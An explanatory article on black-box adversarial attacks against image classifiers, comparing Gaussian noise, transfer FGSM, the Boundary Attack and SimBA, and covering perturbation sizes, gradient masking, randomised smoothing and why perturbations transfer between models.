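# Black-box attacks on image classifiers: what Gaussian noise, transfer FGSM, the Boundary Attack and SimBA each test

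## What is a black-box attack, and what does each of the four tests know about the model?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a label for it. Small, deliberate changes to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make the program return the wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, the change a perturbation, and a method for finding adversarial examples an attack. A white-box attack has access to the target model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attack searches for misclassified inputs without using the target model's parameters or gradients.

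All four robustness tests work without access to the target model's internals. Gaussian noise adds random values to the pixels. Transfer FGSM (fast gradient sign method) computes a perturbation on a different model and reuses it on the target. The Boundary Attack follows the border between two labels, and SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) searches using the target's confidence scores. A classifier can improve on some of these tests and not on others. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) trained networks with an extra penalty that grew out of earlier work on the mouse visual cortex. These networks withstood noise, transfer FGSM and the Boundary Attack better than ordinary networks, but the penalty gave no protection against SimBA.

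### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A grayscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 brightness values, and a colour image of the same size has 3,072, one for each of three colours at each pixel. Researchers usually scale these values to lie between 0 and 1. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write the classifier as two steps. First, a network f gives every label i a score f(x)ᵢ, the probability that image x belongs to that label. Second, the classifier outputs the label with the highest score:

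c(x) = argmaxᵢ f(x)ᵢ

The second step discards most of the information from the first. Suppose a network gives a photograph the scores 0.62 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.08 for fox, and a faint change to a few pixels turns these into 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08. An attacker who sees the scores learns that the change helped a little, but one who sees only the label gets "cat" both times and learns almost nothing.

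Each possible grayscale image of this size is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into regions that each carry one label. The decision boundary is the surface where regions with different labels meet and the two highest scores are equal. The distance from an image to the nearest point on this surface is therefore the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. No practical attack measures that distance exactly. A successful attack gives an upper bound on it, but a failed attack may simply have searched badly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) attribute much of the field's difficulty to this problem, since a few hundred or thousand samples are enough to estimate average behaviour, but the worst case is usually intractable to compute.

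An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives the perturbed image any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, which is strictly harder. On datasets with many similar classes, an untargeted success can mean little. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with a thousand categories, because they considered mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman hardly a meaningful error. For a defender, claiming to resist untargeted attacks is the stronger claim, because the model must resist every wrong label instead of just one.

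### How large is a perturbation?

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog and call it a success. Most work therefore measures the perturbation with one of three sizes. The L0 size counts the pixels that changed. The L2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length: square the change at every pixel, add up the squares and take the square root. The L-infinity size is the largest change at any single pixel. Three perturbations of a 32 by 32 grayscale image show how far these can disagree:

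| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.01 | 1,024 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Sixteen pixels change by 0.08 | 16 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| One pixel changes by 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

All three have the same L2 size. The first shifts brightness by two or three levels out of 256 and is practically invisible, while the last is a single spot that a viewer may well notice. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 also has an L2 size of about 0.32, although its largest pixel change is typically around 0.03. You can therefore infer little about the other sizes from a limit on one of them. Many of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined were claimed to protect against perturbations on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 colour photographs, up to an L-infinity size of 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by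 that much makes a perturbation with an L2 size of about 1.7.

These sizes are a convenience, and nobody claims they capture what people see. Carlini and colleagues call the size-limited attacker a "highly limited" model of real threats. They defend it because it is precise enough to test, and because a classifier that fails against such tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

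### White-box attacks, adversarial training and gradient masking

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works on the loss L, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss, and then pulls the image back into the permitted range if it has strayed outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as

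xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label, and Π for the pull back to the nearest permitted image. FGSM is the same idea with one step of full size. To find out how reliable PGD is, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were all very similar, with no outliers. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better, though they could not exclude rare, isolated perturbations that PGD misses.

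Adversarial training turns such an attack into a method of defence. During training, an attack perturbs each batch of images, and the model learns to classify the perturbed versions correctly. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the parameters solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the result.

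A model that isn't robust can also resist PGD if a defence leaves it without useful gradients. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) named this gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. In their simplest example, the defender replaces a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored image and has no gradient to follow. Masking hides which changes to the image would help the attacker, but it leaves the decision boundary about as close as before. Carlini and colleagues write that the failure of a gradient attack in such a case "does not mean that the space of adversarial perturbations decreased".

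An attacker with full access can also run any black-box attack, so true white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), this is largely why white-box evaluation has become the most common kind. Black-box tests are still useful because they match the access that outsiders have to many deployed systems. They can also expose gradient masking. If a black-box attack beats a white-box attack on the same model, Athalye and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's gradients are misleading.

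### What each test uses

The term "black-box" leaves open how much the attacker may learn from the target. Papernot and colleagues allowed their attacker nothing but labels. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used the same term for an attacker who receives the probability of every class. Some authors add "no-box" for an attacker with no direct access at all, a description that comes close to transfer FGSM. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoided the problem by naming attacks after the information they use. The four tests look like this when sorted the same way:

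| Test | Needed before the search | Needed from the target during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Nothing | Nothing |
| Transfer FGSM | A substitute model, usually trained on similar data | Nothing |
| Boundary Attack | One image that already gets a wrong label | A label for every query |
| SimBA | Nothing | A confidence score for every query |

Gaussian noise has no adversary, since the direction of each change is random and the classifier's outputs don't affect the next draw. Attias and colleagues list random noise among their classes of attack, but it works better as a baseline because it involves no search. If a model fails under mild noise, it can fail without an attacker. Passing the test shows much less, because random draws seldom hit a rare weakness. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have slightly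 less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Noise results are still informative, since *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) connects the error rate under noise to the distance of the decision boundary.

Transfer FGSM runs the white-box attack on a substitute model that the attacker fully controls. It suits an attacker who gets only one try. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, gives the example of someone who wants malware to evade a victim's detector but can't query that detector first. This attacker needs data instead. Most of the transfer attacks in the survey assume a substitute trained on the same kind of images as the target, and success can drop sharply without that overlap. Attias and colleagues used an ordinary network trained without their penalty as the substitute. An outsider attacking a commercial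 system would rarely have a model so similar to the target.

An attacker who lacks training data can build a substitute by querying the target instead. Papernot and colleagues generated synthetic images, had the target label them, and trained the substitute on those labels. A network hosted by the company MetaMind then misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made with the substitute. Results reported for transfer attacks can therefore involve different kinds of access, depending on where the substitute came from.

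The Boundary Attack needs only the final label from the model. Photo applications such as Google Photos provide labels without scores, as do face-recognition services that return only "match" or "no match". Brendel and colleagues tried the attack on two commercial Clarifai models, one for brand names and one for celebrities. Clarifai also returned confidence scores, but the researchers gave the attack only the top label. The attack also needs a starting image that the model already gets wrong. In the untargeted case, random pixels usually work.

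SimBA needs continuous-valued confidence scores from the model, because it tries a small change to the image and keeps it if the score of the correct label falls (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019, *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*). Google Cloud Vision, an online service that labels images, returned such scores when Ilyas and colleagues and Guo and colleagues attacked it, but only for the highest-ranked labels. An attacker can get the full list of scores when a service has few classes, or when the model runs on the attacker's own machine inside an encrypted enclave that hides its parameters. In the enclave case the attacker can also make unlimited queries, whereas online services usually charge for them. In 2018 Clarifai's detector for explicit images cost at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries cost about $2,400.

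Of these levels of access, only scores and labels can be ranked. Scores give more information, since anyone who has all of them can read off the label and run the Boundary Attack. Transfer FGSM can't be ranked against either, because it relies on a substitute model and training images instead of answers to queries. Real attackers can also combine the two resources. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision that used 20 substitute models together with queries to the service. It changed the top label for 91% of 100 test images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image.

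Papers do not always distinguish attacks that use the model's scores from attacks that use only its labels. Attias and colleagues call both SimBA and the Boundary Attack "decision-based", meaning that they rely solely on model outputs. In the same passage, they explain that SimBA accepts changes that lower the model's confidence in the correct class, and a label alone does not reveal that confidence. Guo and colleagues list the Boundary Attack as label-only and SimBA as score-based. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 55 black-box attacks, does the same in slightly different words. The narrower terms are better here because the two attacks receive different information from the model. Under the broader term, a defence that resists the Boundary Attack but fails against SimBA seems to give conflicting results on one type of attack.

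In an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, attacks needed more queries when the classifier returned less information. The attacks were targeted and ran against a single ImageNet classifier with a fixed L-infinity limit of 0.05. With all the probabilities, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6% and needed 49,624. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample and needed about 2.7 million.

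Those figures come from one family of methods, however, and more information helps only if the attack uses it well. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to targets that return only their top label and its score. The adapted attack easily beat the best earlier method for this setting, but in most of their comparison it did worse than an existing attack that used only the label.

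## What does accuracy under Gaussian noise reveal about adversarial robustness?

The noise test has a single setting, the standard deviation σ. For each of the n pixel values in an image x, the tester draws an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Adding these numbers to the image gives a noisy copy:

x′ = x + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The classifier's accuracy at a given σ is the share of noisy copies it labels correctly. Accuracy equals its clean-image value at σ = 0 and generally falls as σ grows. With pixel values between 0 and 1, noise at σ = 0.1 changes a pixel by roughly 25 brightness levels out of 256. The picture looks grainy, but a person can usually still tell a cat from a dog.

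Neural networks lose accuracy under Gaussian noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that is about 76% accurate on clean images. Its accuracy averaged 40.3% over five strengths of Gaussian noise, and a version trained on noisy images reached 67.5%. Such training doesn't remove the errors, though. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on noise at σ = 0.15 correctly labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

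The result can also depend on details other than σ. The noise-trained Inception network was 57% accurate on the strongest noise when the researchers added it in memory, but only 10% accurate on a public set of JPEG images with the same kind of noise. The compression artefacts are hard for a person to spot. Two noise curves are therefore comparable only if the testers prepared their images the same way.

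### Why noise seldom crosses a nearby boundary

Gaussian noise is large by the standards of adversarial perturbations. The squared change to each pixel value averages σ², so the squares sum to about nσ² over n values, and the L2 size of the noise is close to σ√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, noise with σ = 0.1 typically puts the noisy copy at a distance of 5.54 from the original. This distance varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

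A copy at that distance will still usually stay on the correct side of a decision boundary only 0.5 away, because almost all of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, only the component of the noise perpendicular to it changes the image's distance from it. This component is a normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. At σ = 0.1, the image crosses a boundary 0.5 away only if this component exceeds five standard deviations in the boundary's direction, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws.

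In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied the same effect by examining how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. For a flat boundary, they proved that this distance is, with high probability, about √n times the distance to the nearest point on the boundary, up to a constant factor, where n is the number of input values. √n is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 400 for the ImageNet networks they used. The result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough.

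Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who receives m random directions and can combine them into the most damaging perturbation. The necessary size then falls to about √(n/m) times the boundary distance. When m is 1% of n, a perturbation ten times the boundary distance is enough. They checked this on four networks with 1,000 images each, and the average sizes were within 10% of the prediction. The smallest m they measured systematically was 1% of n, which is still far more than a single random direction. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, later extended the theory to other kinds of random noise and found that it predicted the behaviour of deep networks accurately.

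A classifier can thus withstand random noise many times larger than the smallest perturbation that would make it misclassify an image, and even a limited search for such a perturbation closes much of that gap. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, likewise describes adversarial perturbations as needing little computation to find but rarely occurring by chance unless they are large.

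### From an error rate to a distance

Noise results do contain information about the boundary, because the rate at which noisy copies cross it depends on how far away it is. Ford and colleagues start from the simplest case, in which the errors around an image fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat surface. Let d be the distance from the clean image to that surface. A noisy copy is an error when the part of the noise pointing at the surface exceeds d. This part has standard deviation σ, so the error rate μ is

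μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

In the paper's worked example, a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away from the clean image. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, so an error at 0.23 would be unremarkable. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. This small error rate therefore implies an adversarial example that differs from the clean image by an amount a person could barely see.

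The same formula shows how slowly the distance grows as the error rate falls:

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a billion multiplies the distance to the nearest error by only 2.6. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, a noise level that badly degrades an image, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. No practical number of random draws can measure a rate that low, so Ford and colleagues fix the error rate at 1% and look for the σ that produces it. If a defence doubles that σ, the formula implies that it has doubled the distance.

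The relation applies to one image at a time, whereas an accuracy curve averages over the whole test set. An accuracy of 90% could mean that every image fails in a tenth of the draws, or that a tenth of the images always fail and the others never do. In the second case, we would learn little about the boundary around most images. Errors were spread over much of the test set in a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise at σ = 0.1, where about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand at the same σ.

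### What holds for every classifier

The half-space is an assumption, but part of the argument survives without it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by the mathematician Christer Borell, covers error regions of any shape. If the error rate μ around an image is below one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

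The right-hand side is the half-space distance again, because a half-space keeps the noisy copies farther from an error than any other error region with the same probability. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the architecture or training method. A classifier can become robust around noisy images only if its error rate in noise falls almost to zero.

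The inequality doesn't give the same bound for the clean image, which sits at the centre of the noisy copies and about 5.54 from nearly all of them. For example, a classifier could make errors only on images more than 5.71 from the clean one. About 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 would land beyond that radius, and half of the copies would lie within about 0.17 of it, as the inequality requires. But the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the half-space distance. Conversely, a classifier could have a tiny pocket of errors right next to the clean image that random draws almost never hit. Whether noise results are informative about clean images therefore depends on whether real decision boundaries are roughly flat at this scale, which only experiments can settle.

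### How closely do real networks follow the relation?

Ford and colleagues compared two measurements for each test image: the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and the distance to the nearest error PGD found. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks (trained normally, on noise, and adversarially) and two ImageNet networks (trained normally and on noise). Most pairs of measurements lay close to the line that the half-space relation predicts. In one example, a network misclassified about 1.7% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.05. The half-space relation predicts that the nearest error is 0.11 away, and PGD found one at 0.12.

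The relation fits typical images, but individual images can be far off. The classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". From this rate, the relation predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted PGD attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack on the same photograph reached the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. As with any attack, the distances PGD finds are only upper bounds on the distance to the nearest error.

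The adversarially trained network fell farthest from the line, with errors farther away than its noise results predicted. Both training methods raised the σ that a network could tolerate and the distance to the boundary, but training on noise mainly improved the first and adversarial training the second. Comparing the networks by noise alone would therefore overrate the noise-trained one.

An experiment with artificial images gives stronger evidence that fewer errors in noise can mean fewer adversarial examples. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated pictures of curves and trained networks to decide whether each curve crosses itself. A program could compute the correct answers, so they had practically unlimited data and used 66 million training images. A network with ordinary training reached 98.75% accuracy, but a PGD attack with an L2 size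 of 0.15 reduced this to 12.86%. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made the attack over 90% less effective, and the remaining errors were mostly on curves that people also find hard to judge. Natural image datasets are far smaller relative to the difficulty of the task, and the gap between 99.9% and 77.5% on noisy CIFAR-10 images suggests that networks trained on them generalise much less well in noise.

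One of the networks that Ford and colleagues examined broke the pattern. Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and it does resist small L-infinity perturbations. In noise it did worse than an ordinary network:

| Test on MNIST | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
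| Pepper noise (random black pixels) | 81.4% | 27.5% |

The likely reason is that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and the network seems to have learned to threshold them, treating pixels below a certain brightness as black and the rest as white. Thresholding removes any change too small to cross the threshold, even if every pixel changes at once. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some pixels still cross. With a threshold of 0.5, noise at σ = 0.3 would turn about 5% of the black pixels white. The resulting decision boundary is far from flat, so the error rate in noise no longer indicates how small a perturbation can cause an error.

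### Noise as a check on defences

Gradient masking can make PGD miss a classifier's errors, but it doesn't have this effect on the noise test, which uses no gradients. Ford and colleagues used the noise test to re-examine several published ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues had already shown to be ineffective. Before classification, some defences reduced the number of brightness levels per pixel or applied JPEG compression. Others removed noise with a trained denoiser, moved pixels around, or randomly resized and padded the image. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas training a network on noise did. Ford and colleagues argue that this test would have exposed the problem before publication.

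Checking accuracy under Gaussian noise takes only labels and a few lines of code, with no attack to tune. If a defence increases the distance to a roughly flat boundary, accuracy in noise should also improve, so a defence that is claimed to give a large gain but shows none in noise deserves suspicion. The evidence for this check is weaker than it looks, because the researchers already knew that every one of these defences had failed. The experiment therefore shows that noise can flag bad defences, but not how often it would wrongly flag good ones. The MNIST network is one such false alarm, since its resistance to small L-infinity changes is real.

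Passing the noise check is weaker evidence of robustness than failing it is evidence against robustness. A defender can raise accuracy under noise by training on noise, but this moves the decision boundary less than the accuracy curve suggests. Adversarial training also improves accuracy under noise, although it lowers accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images. The networks of Attias and colleagues passed the noise check but gained no robustness to SimBA.

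### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also provide a guarantee, if the defender changes how the classifier reaches its answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any base classifier f and build a new, smoothed classifier g that returns the label f gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest

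Suppose f gives the most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer of g. If all that is known about the other labels is that they share the remaining probability, p_B is at most 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies receiving the same label, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With 99% it is 1.16.

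An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, which can change the labels of some copies. The proof bounds this effect using the worst-case base classifier, the one whose majority vote would change under the smallest shift. That classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. For a shift of size s, the original label's share of the vote can fall to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ) but no lower. In the example with 90% agreement, the original label keeps at least 68% of the vote after a shift of 0.4. At 0.64, its share could fall to one half, and the guarantee ends.

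The half-space relation gives this same radius for an error rate of 1 − p_A. For an ordinary classifier, the radius was only an estimate because it assumed a flat boundary. Smoothing makes it a proven minimum for boundaries of any shape. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the base classifier may still have an adversarial example right next to the image. A defender who adds noise to each query to confuse an attacker, but doesn't take a vote, gets no such guarantee.

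Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if every copy receives the same label, 1,000 copies certify a radius of only about 2.5σ and 100,000 about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a faster method, estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

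The base classifier must also work well in noise, or there will be no clear majority to certify. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares base classifiers trained with and without noise on CIFAR-10, using uniform noise and limiting the sum of all pixel changes to 0.5. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee against changes up to that limit. It was 69.8% with noise training and 10.2% without, which is about the accuracy of guessing among ten classes. A newer approach leaves the classifier unchanged and first cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise.

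Diffusion models have raised certified accuracy considerably. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 size of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 64.4% and 52.4% for diffusion-based smoothing with σ = 0.5. The same system certified nothing at 2.0, because with 10,000 noisy copies the largest L2 size it could certify was about 1.6. Doubling σ to 1.0 raised certified accuracy at 2.0 to 24.0% but lowered it at 1.0 to 37.4%. Sun and colleagues try to reduce this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image.

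Smoothing's main rival for L2 guarantees is the Lipschitz network, whose design limits how fast its scores can change as the image changes. The gap between the two highest scores then gives a safe radius directly, with complete certainty and a single run of the network. Brau and colleagues argue that smoothing's high computing cost and merely probabilistic guarantee strongly hinder its use. It still certifies far more ImageNet pictures at larger radii. The strongest model in Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, is a Lipschitz network with two billion parameters:

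| ImageNet classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at L2 size 1.0 | Noisy copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 37% | 100,000 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model, Sun and colleagues | 74.4% | 52.4% | 10,000 |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% | None |

Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate of this kind guarantees that the label is stable, not that it is correct, so a confident mistake can also receive one. The L2 limit also allows only small changes when a perturbation affects every pixel. A perturbation with an L2 size of 1.0, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each pixel value by less than one brightness level.

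*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tries to reduce the computation smoothing needs by replacing the certificate with a faster check, calibrated on a small set of images. In the paper's ImageNet experiments, standard smoothing ran the network 2,000 times per image and certified 70% of predictions at an L2 perturbation size of 0.14. The faster check needed 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label, and approved 56%. It guarantees only that, on average, an attacker can change the label and still get approval for at most 5% of inputs, so any single approval may be wrong.

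## How does transfer FGSM work, and why do perturbations carry over between models?

Gaussian noise seldom fools a classifier because almost all of it runs parallel to the decision boundary. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient of the loss to set the direction of the perturbation. In a transfer attack, the gradient comes from a substitute model, so the attack works only if the target is vulnerable in the same directions.

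### The best single step

For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately a linear function of the pixel changes:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at pixel value i. The attacker may change each value by at most ε and wants to make the sum as large as possible. Since the limit on one pixel doesn't depend on the others, the attacker can maximise each term separately. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives

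δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, because an L-infinity limit caps each pixel's change separately.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses the same approximation to derive the best perturbation under other limits. It is proportional to the gradient under an L2 limit, and goes entirely into the pixels with the largest gradients when the limit is on the sum of absolute changes.

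A linear classifier shows how much the direction of a perturbation matters. Suppose its score adds up 3,072 pixel values, each with a weight of size 0.01, and the attacker may change each value by 0.03. FGSM gives every change the same sign as its weight, so the score moves by 0.03 × 0.01 × 3,072, or 0.92. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by only 0.03 × 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.017. The two perturbations have the same L2 and L-infinity sizes, but the FGSM perturbation has 55 times the effect. Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument against the view that adversarial examples come from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, since a simple linear model with enough pixels has them too.

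For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit. One such model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates the most damaging perturbation, but at the same ε it still made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. Both attacks used the gradient of the model they were attacking.

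### Running the transfer test

The transfer test has five steps:

1. Choose or train a substitute that performs the same task as the target.
2. For each test image, compute the gradient of the substitute's loss for the correct label, and keep only the signs.
3. Multiply the signs by ε, add them to the image, and clip any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
4. Give the image to the target and record whether the label is still correct.
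5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a range of ε values and plot the target's accuracy against ε.

The whole curve needs only one gradient per image, because a change of ε doesn't affect the signs.

Papers report either accuracy or attack success rate, and the two are easy to confuse. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, define accuracy as the share of all test images that the target labels correctly under attack. They define the success rate of an untargeted attack as the share of images the target originally labelled correctly that it mislabels under attack. If an attack lowers a target's accuracy from 80% to 40%, its success rate is therefore 50%. Dong and colleagues recommend plotting the full curve across values of ε, since the better of two defences could change with ε in their comparison of 16 models.

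### Early measurements

Christian Szegedy and colleagues noticed by 2013 that networks with different architectures or training sets often misclassify the same adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how far this extends beyond neural networks. They divided the MNIST training images into five separate sets and trained one model of each type on each set. With ε = 0.3, logistic regression models misclassified over 94% of the examples made against other logistic regression models, and neural networks misclassified at least 49% of those made against other neural networks.

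Perturbations also transferred between types of model. A decision tree misclassified 87% of the examples made on a logistic regression model, and a support vector machine misclassified 91%. Neural networks were the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.8% and 38% depending on which type of model the examples were made on. The low end of that range may partly reflect smaller perturbations, since the attack on decision trees changed the images only about a tenth as much as the other attacks did. Papernot and colleagues also trained logistic regression substitutes for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to each. The resulting adversarial examples fooled the Amazon classifier 96% of the time and the Google classifier 89% of the time.

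MNIST digits are small and simple, so these results left open whether perturbations would transfer between large networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested this with five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. Their FGSM perturbations changed pixels by about 23 brightness levels out of 255. They also tried Gaussian noise of the same average size, which makes a direct comparison possible:

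| Target network | Accuracy under Gaussian noise | Accuracy under FGSM from another network | Accuracy under FGSM from its own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 83% | 25–46% | 12% |
| ResNet-101 | 86% | 20–41% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 23–40% | 10% |
| VGG-16 | 74% | 22–29% | 0% |
| GoogLeNet | 67% | 8–23% | 2% |

A borrowed gradient did far more damage than noise with every substitute, though less than the target's own gradient.

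Transfer depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. Liu and colleagues used an optimiser instead of FGSM and completely fooled each network with average changes of less than two brightness levels, but the other networks still labelled 84% to 100% of those images correctly. Specific wrong labels rarely transferred. Even when the researchers made larger perturbations to produce a chosen label on one network, another network gave that label at most 4% of the time.

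### Why do models share weaknesses?

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by the same near-linearity that motivated FGSM. They suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on that task. Different samples of the data give roughly the same linear classifier, so the networks' gradients should have similar signs. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to two shallow models, a linear one and a radial basis function network, which responds mainly to inputs close to stored points. When the deep network and the linear model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the radial basis function network. The higher agreement with the linear model supports the explanation, but the radial basis function network also shared many of the deep network's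 mistakes, since random choices among nine wrong digits would agree only about 11% of the time. They attributed this to a linear component in the radial basis function network's behaviour, and acknowledged that their hypothesis didn't explain every error.

Later measurements count against a literal reading of the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the image space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. However, FGSM needs only a rough linear trend, which could still hold across many small changes in slope.

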